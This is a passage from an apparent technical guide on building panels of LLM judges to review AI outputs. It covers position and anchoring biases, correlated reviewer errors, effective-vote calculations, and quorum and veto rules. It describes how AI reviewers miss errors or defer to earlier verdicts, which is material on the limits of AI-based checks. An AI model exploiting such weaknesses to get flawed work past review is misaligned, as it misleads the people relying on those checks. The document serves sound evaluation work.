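The order of the answers mattered even more. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges changed their choice of winner in 55.4% of cases. Random error alone can't easily explain this. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time, two independent attempts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. The Gemma judge changed its choice 78.8% of the time, about the rate expected if it picked whichever answer came first 88% of the time.

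Showing each pair in both orders and counting a reversal as a tie cancels this bias, but also discards any real preference in those cases. The order of evidence can also affect a reviewer that approves or rejects a single output. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had a model judge 300 claims from a fixed set of passages. They compared the verdict from a single reading with the majority verdict from five readings with the passages reshuffled. Only one of the two verdicts was correct on 8% of the claims.

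### What instructions and personas can change

Telling a reviewer which checks to perform can make it noticeably better. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Two open models caught 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper, for instance by comparing numbers in the abstract with those in the tables.

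Building a whole panel from one model by giving each copy a different *persona*, such as a strict examiner or a lenient one, is unlikely to help much and can make a weak judge less accurate. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that six personas changed the accuracy of Qwen3-14B, a fairly strong judge, by only 0.08 points. A lenient persona reduced the accuracy of the weaker Llama-3.1-8B from 86.8% to 76.6%.

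Giving reviewers different personas can make their errors slightly less correlated. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026), where models judged how similar stories were, the average error correlation was 0.388 among the more distinct personas and 0.461 among the others. But the more distinct personas were less accurate individually, and majority votes of the two groups were about equally accurate, at 75.3% and 76.0%. Kohli tried rewording the prompts, reordering the labels, asking for step-by-step reasoning and changing the amount of randomness, but the panel of nine judges stayed between 1.94 and 2.18 effective votes.

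Giving reviewers different things to look for is more promising than giving them different personas. In a small test on two software libraries, Song asked models to review the code as an attacker, a defender or an architect. When the same model took two of these perspectives, its reviews shared 22.8% of their combined findings on average. Two different models with the same perspective shared 15.2%. Changing the perspective therefore produced fairly different lists, although nobody checked how many of the findings were real.

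An instruction can direct a reviewer's attention and make the reviewer more or less willing to approve, but it is unlikely to supply a fact the model doesn't know or correct a misconception it learned in training. If three copies of one model believe the same false claim, a strict persona may make all three reject more answers, including correct ones, without helping any of them recognise that the claim is false. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) likewise suggests that several different reviewers can be more effective than one reviewer asked repeatedly with varied prompts.

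### Evidence and tools

Access to evidence can help even when the reviewer is the same model as the producer. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave a model ten of its own attempts at each task and had it choose the best. They did this with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 on reports, spreadsheets, code and other office work, and measured the improvement over a single attempt.

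| Method of choosing | Gain with Gemini 3.5 Flash (points) | Gain with Claude Opus 4.8 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Reviewer with source files and tools | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| The same, with a checking procedure and written checks | 4.4 | 4.1 |

One such check tells the reviewer to confirm that a growth rate covers the years named in its label. The files and tools produced about half of the gain, and the rest came from telling the reviewer how to use them. Running separate checks in separate sessions also helped slightly. In the full system, which also revised the chosen attempt, combining two investigations in one session lowered the score by 0.8 points. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a reviewer from another model family, so their results can't show whether one would have added more. But the results are a good reason to give a reviewer the source files before paying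 for another reviewer that only reads the output.

Giving reviewers more material can make their reviews worse. Alharbi found that reviewers caught fewer errors and gave higher scores when they received a paper's figures along with its text. But half of the text-only reviews described figures that the model had never received. An organisation should therefore test whether its reviewers can use a given kind of evidence.

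Shared evidence can also create shared errors. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), models had to notice when documents were out of date. When they also received a record about the documents, they relied on it more than on the texts and missed problems that it left out. When Gemini and GPT-5.5 were warned that the record was incomplete, they caught most or all of the problems it had caused them to miss, but their false alarms also returned. At least one reviewer can work from the original sources without a summary, so that a faulty one doesn't mislead the whole panel.

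### Why the first verdicts should be sealed

A *sealed* verdict is one that a reviewer records, with its reasons, before it sees any other reviewer's opinion. Without this precaution, an earlier score can influence the reviewer's own. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts described the text as a revision and included a random earlier score below 4. With these prompts, seven of the eight models gave lower scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its scores by 0.71 points on average, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points.

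The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 a set of business messages that people had sorted into three categories. An earlier model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes on its own, but only 11.3% when it saw the earlier model's label. On another set, GPT-4.1 classified 167 messages correctly without a label. When the researchers showed it a wrong label for each, it switched to that label on 17 (10.2%).

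In the running example, the first reviewer approves 20 wrong answers, and an independent second reviewer would reject 16 of them. Suppose seeing the first approval halves those rejections, roughly as the wrong label halved GPT-4.1's corrections. The two reviewers would then both approve 12 wrong answers instead of four. The record would still show two approvals for each, though the second added little information.

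Telling a reviewer to ignore earlier opinions is not a reliable substitute for hiding them. Such a warning removed the average loss of accuracy in the message experiment. But when Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a warning on one text, it didn't reduce the effect on GPT-4.1's scores. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the effect on that text.

Reviewers need to record their first verdicts privately before exchanging opinions, because once they have seen one another's views, nobody can recover what each would have concluded alone. The panel can still share and discuss the verdicts later.

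Other information needs a decision case by case. It makes sense to hide the producer's conclusion when the reviewer's job is to reach one separately. Pavlíček and colleagues did this in a system where some models proposed quotations for or against a claim, and the model auditing each quotation judged what it showed without knowing the proposer's view. Hiding the author's identity may matter less. Alharbi found that prestigious affiliations changed neither the scores nor the number of errors caught, but tested only two models.

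It is less clear whether reviewers should see the original request. In Song's experiment, withholding it raised the F1 scores of the two weaker outside models by two or three points but didn't raise GPT-5.4's. Song didn't test these differences for significance, and the gain for the weakest model shrinks to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing. A reviewer without the request also can't tell whether the output omits something the user asked for, so at least one reviewer should see it.

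### A stronger reviewer or a more different one

The best reviewer to add is accurate and tends to make different mistakes from the others. Kim and colleagues showed that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so such a reviewer is hard to find.

When reviewers are equally accurate, choosing a varied group helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* compared groups of models with similar capability. Groups chosen for their diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. They gave 0.9 fewer per 100 questions on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and 4.3 fewer on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder one. But on the harder test, the diverse groups also left more questions without a majority answer and gave slightly fewer correct answers.

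When reviewers differ in accuracy, Gorbett and colleagues' formula for joint approvals allows a rough comparison. Suppose the panel in the running example has one reviewer, which approves 20% of wrong answers, and needs a second. One candidate is equally accurate, comes from a different family and has an error correlation of 0.26 with the first reviewer. Together, the two would both approve about 8.2 of every 100 wrong answers, as calculated earlier. Another candidate comes from the same family and has a correlation of 0.36, but approves only 10% of wrong answers. With that candidate, both reviewers would approve about 6.3 of every 100 wrong answers (100 × (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.36 × 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 6.3).

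The stronger reviewer is the better choice here. The candidate from the other family would have to approve no more than about 14% of wrong answers to match it. A candidate whose errors were almost unrelated to the first reviewer's would be the better choice, but a different brand name is weak evidence that its errors are unrelated.

A model's size and reputation are also weak evidence that it will be the stronger reviewer. In the fact-checking study by Pavlíček and colleagues, a small Qwen model with 9 billion parameters judged 186 of the 300 claims correctly, while a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model got 156 right and a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model got 157. The two larger models abstained much more often, perhaps partly because the researchers had developed the prompt using the small model.

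The two larger models also made more similar mistakes than the two Qwen models did, despite coming from different companies. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model gained most when the small Qwen model audited the evidence, because only one of the two tended to avoid giving a verdict. Yet the pair reached only 186 correct verdicts, the same as the small model alone, so adding a reviewer that makes up for another's weakness doesn't always make the pair better than its best member.

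Overall, the evidence favours choosing reviewers for accuracy first, then using differences in their errors to decide between candidates of similar accuracy. The main exception is the model that produced the output. Even if it is the strongest available, it shouldn't be the only reviewer, because it is the most likely to accept its own mistakes as correct.

### Composing a panel

1. List the errors that would do the most harm, and write instructions that name a check for each.
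2. Find the most accurate reviewer for this kind of output. If it is the model that produced the output, run it in a new session and pair it with another model.
3. Choose a second reviewer of similar accuracy, preferably from a family other than the producer's. Leave out a much weaker model, even if it would add variety.
4. Give the reviewers the original sources and the tools to check them. Divide long lists of checks between separate sessions.
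5. Remove the producer's conversation, earlier scores and other reviewers' comments from what each reviewer sees. Show the request to at least one reviewer. If the task is to compare answers, show them in both orders.
6. Record every verdict and its reasons before any reviewer sees another's.
7. Try the panel on outputs with known errors, and add a third reviewer only if it catches errors that the first two miss without raising too many false alarms.

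## Testing a panel on outputs whose answers are known

An organisation can measure how often its reviewers make the same mistakes by giving them outputs it already knows to be right or wrong. The test doesn't require access to the models' training data or internal workings, and it counts shared errors whatever their cause.

1. Collect outputs like those the panel will review, and establish by some other means whether each one is right. The panel's own verdicts can't settle this.
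2. Have every reviewer check every output separately, with the instructions, evidence and tools it will have in real use.
3. For each reviewer, record a 1 for every wrong verdict and a 0 for every right one.
4. For each pair of reviewers, compute the correlation between their errors.
5. Average the correlations over all pairs and convert the average into effective votes.
6. Repeat the calculation on many random resamples of the items, to see how much the result depends on a few of them.

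The usual measure for step 4 is the phi coefficient, φ. If two reviewers are wrong on shares p₁ and p₂ of the items, and both are wrong on a share p₁₂, then:

φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

This is Gorbett and colleagues' formula for joint approvals, solved for the correlation. It gives 0 if the errors coincide as often as they would by chance, and 1 if the two reviewers are wrong on exactly the same items. Suppose two reviewers check the same 250 wrong answers and each approves 50. If their errors were independent, about 10 answers would be approved by both. If 26 are, φ is (0.104 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.4.

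A φ computed on all the outputs mixes false accepts with false rejects, so anyone worried mainly about false accepts should also compute it on the wrong outputs alone. Unequal accuracy also lowers the maximum possible φ. If one reviewer errs on 5% of items and another on 20%, φ can't exceed 0.46, even if the second makes every mistake the first makes. A low φ between reviewers of very different accuracy is therefore weak evidence that their errors are unrelated.

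### Effective votes

A panel's number of effective votes is the number of independent reviewers whose average verdict would vary as much as the panel's. The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers and so add less information than the same number of people from different neighbourhoods.

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short derivation. Suppose each of k reviewers is wrong with probability p. If their errors are independent, the share of reviewers who are wrong has variance p(1 − p)/k. If each pair's errors have correlation φ̄, each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of φ̄p(1 − p), and the variance becomes:

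p(1 − p) × (1 + (k − 1)φ̄) / k

Independent reviewers would produce the same variance if there were this many of them:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

With a correlation of 0.4, three reviewers give 3/1.8 = 1.67 effective votes, and nine give 2.14. Adding more reviewers can't raise the total above 1/φ̄, which is 2.5 here, because averaging removes the part of the errors that differs between reviewers but leaves the part they share. Accuracy has a similar limit. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) showed in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that under one standard model of correlated errors, a majority vote's error rate stays above a fixed floor however many models vote.

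### The running example with correlated errors

The number of effective votes describes how much the average verdict varies, but it doesn't give the probability that all the reviewers approve a wrong answer. A *beta-binomial model* can estimate that probability. It adds to Eckhardt and Lee's model the assumption that the difficulty of the wrong answers follows a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1.

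Two numbers fix the distribution: the average error rate p and the correlation ρ. Its parameters are:

s = 1/ρ − 1, a = p × s, b = (1 − p) × s

In the running example, each reviewer approves 20% of the wrong answers. If the correlation among those approvals is 0.4, then s = 1.5, a = 0.3 and b = 1.2. The probability that all three approve a wrong answer is:

a/s × (a + 1)/(s + 1) × (a + 2)/(s + 2) = 0.20 × 0.52 × 0.657 ≈ 0.068

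All three reviewers approve 6.8 of the 100 wrong answers, compared with 0.8 if their errors were independent. The first reviewer approves a wrong answer 20% of the time. When it does, the second approves the same answer 52% of the time, and when both have approved it, the third does so 66% of the time.

The next table applies the same correlation to the mistaken rejections of correct answers.

| Who must approve | Wrong answers accepted, of 100 (independent) | Wrong answers accepted, of 100 (correlation 0.4) | Correct answers rejected, of 900 (independent) | Correct answers rejected, of 900 (correlation 0.4) |
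|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 20 | 20 | 45 | 45 |
| At least two of the three | 10.4 | 17.5 | 6.5 | 35.1 |
| All three | 0.8 | 6.8 | 128.4 | 88.4 |

Requiring unanimity still removes about two thirds of the false accepts, but requiring only a majority removes just an eighth. Adding reviewers barely improves the majority rule, because even a very large panel using it would approve about 15 of the 100 wrong answers.

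The beta shape is an assumption, and it affects some results more than others. In the earlier example with 80 easy and 20 plausible wrong answers, the exact number that all three reviewers approve is 10.3, and the beta-binomial model gives 10.1. In the example where half the wrong answers fooled nobody, the exact number is 3.2 and the model gives 4.2.

### Repeated samples of one model

The beta-binomial model has predicted the accuracy of real panels well when every vote comes from the same model. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked models to choose the better of two answers, sampled each model several times with some randomness, and took a majority vote. On LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges, the median gap between actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted by assuming independent votes was 7.8 percentage points. Allowing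 for correlation cut the gap to 0.8 points. On another benchmark, PandaLM, it fell from 9.3 points to 0.4.

The researchers estimated the correlation from the votes themselves, so this is a good test of whether the model has the right shape, but not of whether it can predict results on new items. Repeated samples also suit the model unusually well because every vote comes from an equally able reviewer.

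On LLMBar, errors in repeated samples from the same Qwen3 model had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. At 0.95, five samples are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one sample and 48.2% with five. MiniMax models had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71, so five samples were equivalent to about 1.3 or 1.4 independent votes. When Yang and colleagues combined different models, those panels also did worse than they would have if the models' errors had been independent.

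### Nine models and about two votes

Kohli made the most detailed measurement of a mixed panel. It had nine reviewers from seven model families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Three of the four tests came from ChaosNLI, a collection in which 100 people labelled every item. In MNLI and SNLI, a reviewer reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses which of two explanations better connects two events. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of these three tests and took the most common human label as the correct answer. The fourth test, RewardBench, asks which of two model answers is better.

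| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy (%) | Best member (%) | Panel accuracy predicted under independence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

On MNLI the average error correlation was 0.391, which would limit a panel of any size to about 2.6 effective votes. Five of the nine judges already provided 1.96 effective votes. Removing one judge improved the panel's accuracy in six of the nine cases.

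All nine judges were right on 290 of the MNLI items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, there would be, on average, less than one item that all nine got wrong. The beta-binomial model fits these results closely. With Kohli's average error rate of 32.5% and the correlation of 0.391, it predicts that all nine will be right on 288 items and wrong on 47, and that the majority will be right on 71% of all the items.

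Unanimous labels were still more likely to be right. The judges all agreed on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, while the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the items where at least one judge disagreed. But if the judges had been independent, only about 0.02% of the unanimous labels would have been wrong, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk of error by a factor of several hundred.

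The prediction of 94% already partly accounts for difficulty. Kohli divided the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, and simulated independent votes using each judge's error rates within each group. This explained only 6.8% of the gap between predicted and actual accuracy, and using ten groups explained 13.5%. But human disagreement shows which items are hard for people, not for models, so difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense may account for much of the rest.

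Belonging to the same family made little difference to how correlated two judges were. The two same-family pairs had correlations of 0.437 and 0.435, compared with an average of 0.389 for pairs from different families. Two pairs are too few for a reliable estimate, but the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families: Claude with Gemini (0.603), GPT-4o with Claude (0.588) and Mistral with DeepSeek (0.564). Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the number of effective votes to 1.93.

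#### The human comparison and the answer key

Kohli estimates that human annotators provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three ChaosNLI tests, about twice as many as the models. This estimate is indirect because the published data give only the number of people who chose each label. For each item, the calculation draws ten labels at random from those totals, which treats the annotators as interchangeable. It can't show whether particular people, such as colleagues with the same training, repeat one another's mistakes, so a small team of specialists might provide fewer effective votes.

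The answer key is also open to question, because when people disagree about an item, the most common label isn't necessarily the only reasonable one. Of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of the data with the most human disagreement. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the label the panel preferred. Some of these shared "errors" are probably defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

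Ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation, though. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. It had even fewer on RewardBench, whose answer key doesn't depend on a vote among annotators.

### Thirty-two reviewers and three ways of counting

A larger and newer panel did no better by this measure. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave the same three ChaosNLI tests to 32 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With errors counted against the most common human label, the panel had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes, which the formula converts to an average correlation of 0.43 to 0.49. The majority vote beat the best individual model only on SNLI, by 86.5% to 85.3%.

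But a panel's size in "effective votes" depends on what its verdicts are used for. Suppose 60% of people choose one label for an item, 30% a second and 10% a third. A model that picks the second label and a model that picks the third are equally wrong by the answer key, although three times as many people chose the second label. Someone who wants to know how people's opinions divide needs a measure that distinguishes these two errors.

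Li and colleagues therefore compared the share of models choosing each label with the share of people choosing it, and calculated how many randomly drawn human labels would match the human shares equally well on average. On MNLI, the panel's average squared error was 0.197. The expected error is about 0.454 for one random human label, 0.227 for two and 0.151 for three, so the 32 models came as close as 2.3 human labels would. A third measure describes only how varied the models' departures from the human distribution are.

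| What the number estimates | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent votes on the single correct label | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Human labels that would match the division of human opinion equally well | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Human labels whose departures from it would be equally varied | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The first row is the relevant one for deciding whether to accept or reject an output. The third row can be misleading, because reviewers can be varied without being accurate. Li and colleagues constructed two artificial panels, and the more varied one had a 25% larger squared error.

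#### Swapping one or two members

Choosing the right members mattered more than adding members. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and tried every panel that differed by one or two members. They tested both sizes on the three ChaosNLI tests and a set of comments labelled for toxicity, for a total of eight cases. In all eight, at least one of the new panels was both more accurate and more varied than the starting panel. The most varied of the more accurate panels gained 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, while panels chosen for accuracy alone gained 0.7 to 2.7 points.

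On SNLI, for example, the most varied of these five-member panels had Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, ranked 30th and 32nd out of 32 models, in place of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-max, ranked first and fourth. Accuracy rose from 86.85% to 87.1%.

This seems to contradict the advice to leave out much weaker models, but the evidence is limited. A gain of 0.25 points is two or three items in a thousand, and the researchers scored the panels on the same items they had used to choose them. Among 3,645 candidate panels of five, some would look slightly better by luck. The result shows that the most accurate models can duplicate one another so much that a panel can do without one of them. Family labels were again a poor guide to which models duplicate one another. Limiting a nine-member panel to one model per developer raised the variety measure by about 0.1 on two tests and not at all on the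 third.

### A panel that beat every member

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) at Amazon had better results on a more objective task. In *SynthAVE*, they had models check whether a product description supported a stated attribute (such as "color: silver"). They ran seven models from different developers with three prompts each, and each of the 21 configurations labelled 12,726 cases as correct, incorrect or unknown. The average error correlation was 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes, hardly more than Kohli's panel had. Yet the majority vote was right on 95.2% of the cases, compared with 92.1% for the best single configuration.

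The correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Each family contributed only one model, so the first figure compares a model with itself under a different prompt and doesn't measure the correlation between two different models from one developer. The results do support changing the model before changing the prompt. Three different models with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%.

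The answer key favours the panel. A program generated the descriptions and their intended labels. Scarinci and colleagues accepted the intended label without human review whenever the panel's majority matched it, which happened in 88.9% of cases. An expert decided the rest. If the program and the majority made the same mistake, it entered the answer key as the correct label.

To check this, an expert examined 400 of the automatically accepted labels and overturned 12. None came from the 100 cases where all 21 configurations had agreed, though with only 100 cases, the true error rate there could still be as high as about 3%. After weighting the sample, the researchers estimated that 2.37% of the accepted labels were wrong, or about 2.1% of the whole dataset. Correcting those labels would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93.1%. If the best configuration gave the right answer in half of those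 cases and the majority's wrong answer in the other half, its accuracy would stay at 92.1%, and the panel's lead would shrink from 3.1 points to 1 point.

That would still be an advantage. The configurations also varied widely in accuracy, from 76.3% to 92.1%, and the beta-binomial model, which assumes they are equally accurate, fits them badly. Given their average accuracy and correlation, the model predicts that all 21 would be correct on about 54% of cases, but all 21 were correct on 36%.

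### When a panel beats its best member

Two panels can have the same number of effective votes and differ in whether they beat their best member, because the formula ignores how much better that member is than the others. For three reviewers, an exact identity shows what matters. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, writes the panel's gain over its best member as:

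G = 1 − B − 3D + 2F

B is the accuracy of the best member, D is the average share of items that a pair of members both get wrong, and F is the share that all three get wrong. The majority is wrong when at least two members are wrong. Adding up the three pairs gives 3D, but this counts an item three times if all three members get it wrong. Each such item should count only once, so the majority's error rate is 3D − 2F. The panel is more accurate than its best member if this is less than 1 − B, the best member's error rate.

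On the wrong answers in the running example, with a correlation of 0.4, D is 0.104 and F is 0.068. Each reviewer's error rate is 0.2 and the majority's is 0.175, so voting helps slightly. Suppose one reviewer is replaced with a better one that approves only 10% of the wrong answers, and the correlations stay at 0.4. The better reviewer and either of the others both approve 6.8% of the wrong answers, so 3D is 0.104 + 0.068 + 0.068 = 0.24, and F can't be more than 0.068. The majority therefore approves at least 10.4% of the wrong answers, which is more than the better reviewer approves alone.

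In a group of three models, majority voting helps when the two weaker models are both right on an item the best one gets wrong, and harms when they are both wrong on an item it gets right. Donghwan Kim compared these cases in every possible group of three from 30 models on MMLU-Pro, 22 on TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) and 20 on MuSiQue (which requires combining facts from several documents). Harm was on average 2.7 to 3.9 times as common as help. The majority beat the best model in 9.95% of the groups on MMLU-Pro, 4.68% on TruthfulQA and 0.61% on MuSiQue.

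These rates are low partly because the groups included many badly matched models that nobody would deliberately combine. The comparison also assumes that the user already knows which member is best. When half of the items were used to pick the best member and the other half to test it, which is closer to the choice an organisation faces, the shares rose to 16.2%, 12.8% and 3.4%. Voting still did worse than the apparent best member in most groups.

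A panel is most likely to beat the best single reviewer if its members are about equally accurate and their errors overlap little. Selecting members for diversity alone can make their accuracy less equal. One measure of diversity, the share of items that at least one of a pair gets wrong, had a rank correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the members' average error rate, so the groups that looked most diverse were mostly the weakest. It makes sense to compare the panel with the best single reviewer, chosen on one set of labelled items and tested on another.

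A panel can be useful even if its majority vote is no more accurate than its best member. It may produce fewer false accepts under a stricter rule, and its disagreements show which outputs need another look. Better ways of combining verdicts recover some of the lost accuracy, but Kohli found that even with access to the correct answers, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected from independent reviewers.

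### How many labelled items to use

In Kohli's experiments, the estimate of effective votes became stable with 200 to 300 items. That is a reasonable minimum for a similar task, but those judges were wrong about a third of the time. More accurate reviewers need a larger test, because the estimate depends on the number of errors and they make fewer of them.

Suppose again that each reviewer approves 20% of the wrong outputs. With 25 wrong outputs, two independent reviewers would both approve about one of them, and reviewers with a correlation of 0.4 would both approve two or three. Chance could easily produce that difference. With 250 wrong outputs, the expected numbers are 10 and 26, which are much easier to tell apart. If only 10% of normal outputs are wrong, finding 250 wrong ones requires labelling about 2,500. Collecting known failures from past work or inserting errors deliberately takes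 less effort, provided the inserted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

The labels can also be used to build the panel, as well as to measure correlation. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, divide them into three sets: one for choosing the reviewers, one for fitting the rule that combines their verdicts, and one for deciding which combination to deploy. An organisation that reports the winning panel's accuracy should measure it on a fourth set. The winning panel's score on the third set will be too high, because it was picked partly by luck.

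This effect grows with the number of panels compared. In the standard bound that Zhu and colleagues use, the possible loss from picking the wrong candidate scales with √(log C / n), where C is the number of candidates and n is the number of items used to choose between them. Halving that loss takes four times as many items. With a few hundred labels, it is therefore better to compare a handful of plausible panels than thousands.

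The same shortage limits how complicated the combining rule can be. Seven reviewers who each approve or reject can produce 128 patterns of verdicts, and a rule that learns a separate answer for each pattern needs several examples of most of them. Zhu and colleagues found that simpler rules had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, although the difference was statistically clear in only 11.

### Why agreement scores don't measure accuracy

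Labelled items are expensive, so it is tempting to report how much the reviewers agree and treat that as evidence of quality. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) defines as:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between the reviewers, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same verdicts were spread over the items at random. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The formula does not use the correct answers.

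A high alpha can mean that reviewers share errors. In the running example, reviewers with independent errors have an alpha of about 0.46. If all three made exactly the same mistakes, alpha would be 1, but each would still be wrong on 65 of the 1,000 answers, and the second and third reviewers would add nothing. A moderate alpha doesn't prove that reviewers' errors are independent. Kohli's nine judges had alphas between 0.55 and 0.58 on the three ChaosNLI tests, which annotation researchers consider only moderate agreement, yet they provided little more than two effective votes.

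Correlations between raw scores have the same weakness. Acharya and colleagues measured average correlations among 13 judges of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third, and calculated that the panel could be worth at most about 2.0 effective judges on the first two and 1.4 on the third. But good judges give similar scores even when their errors are unrelated, so ceilings based on scores probably underestimate how much independent checking the judges provide. The number of effective votes should be calculated from the judges' errors, which requires an answer key.

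*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that agreement scores are also hard to interpret when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two reviewers each reject 20 of 1,000 outputs, and 10 of those rejections are the same. They agree on 98% of the outputs, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.49, because two reviewers who each approve 98% of outputs would agree on about 96% by chance. Reporting the raw percentage alongside kappa lets readers see this difference.

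The clearest evidence that reviewers can agree more without becoming more accurate comes from an experiment on scoring instructions. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five AI judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google score summaries, medical conversations and chat replies. A model then rewrote the parts of the instructions on which the judges disagreed most. On the summaries, agreement among the judges (alpha) rose from 0.577 to 0.646, but their agreement with human experts showed no detectable change. The rank correlation with the experts moved by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

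Rewriting an equal number of randomly chosen clauses left alpha almost unchanged, so choosing contested clauses did matter for agreement. Han and Kim suggest that when an instruction has two possible readings, the rewriting model can pick the one the experts didn't intend, and all the judges then follow it. They recommend using disagreement to find the unclear instructions, and a small set of human labels to decide what those instructions should mean.

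## Turning separate verdicts into one decision

The simplest aggregation rules count approvals. They accept an output if at least q of the n reviewers approve it, where q is the quorum. A majority rule sets q just above half of n, and a unanimity rule sets it equal to n. A veto rule counts rejections instead. If v rejections are enough to block an output, and every reviewer answers, the rule is equivalent to a quorum of n − v + 1.

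Raising the quorum reduces false accepts and increases false rejects. In the running example with independent errors, moving from a majority to unanimity cuts the wrong answers accepted from 10.4 to 0.8, but raises the correct answers rejected from about 7 to about 128. Unanimity therefore rejects almost 13 more correct answers for each additional wrong answer it keeps out. This is worthwhile if a false accept does more than 13 times as much harm as a false reject, as it might for a change to a customer database, but not for a draft email. When the errors have a correlation of 0.4, the ratio falls to about five correct answers for each wrong one.

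Adding reviewers gives more quorums to choose from. This table uses the same reviewers, with independent errors.

| Approvals required | Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | Correct answers rejected (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 10.4 | 6.5 |
| Three of three | 0.8 | 128.4 |
| Four of five | 0.7 | 20.3 |
| Five of five | 0.03 | 203.6 |

Requiring four of five reviewers to accept an answer looks better on both counts than requiring all three of three, but only because their errors are assumed to be independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, under the beta-binomial model, the four-of-five rule accepts 9.4 wrong answers and the three-of-three rule accepts 6.8.

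*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested panels that accepted a database query only if every reviewer approved it. The study took the six open models that were best at writing queries, had each write 82, and tried every panel of one to six of them as reviewers. A query counted as correct if it gave the same results as a human-written one on ten test databases. Some single reviewers approved nearly every correct query but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones. The best pairs and trios still approved nearly all the correct queries and accepted somewhat fewer incorrect ones. Panels of four or five accepted few incorrect queries but rejected more correct ones. Five of the six models rarely wrote an incorrect query, so the false-accept rates are based on few cases.

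### Letting a minority block an output

A veto that needs several objections is a compromise between a majority and unanimity. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Beyond Consensus* on reviewers that approve too readily. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models. Most reviewers approved more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

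The researchers estimated what share of each model's comments was valid. With a majority vote, the worst estimate for the six models was off by 14.8 percentage points. When four objections were enough to block a comment, the worst estimate was off by 2.8 points.

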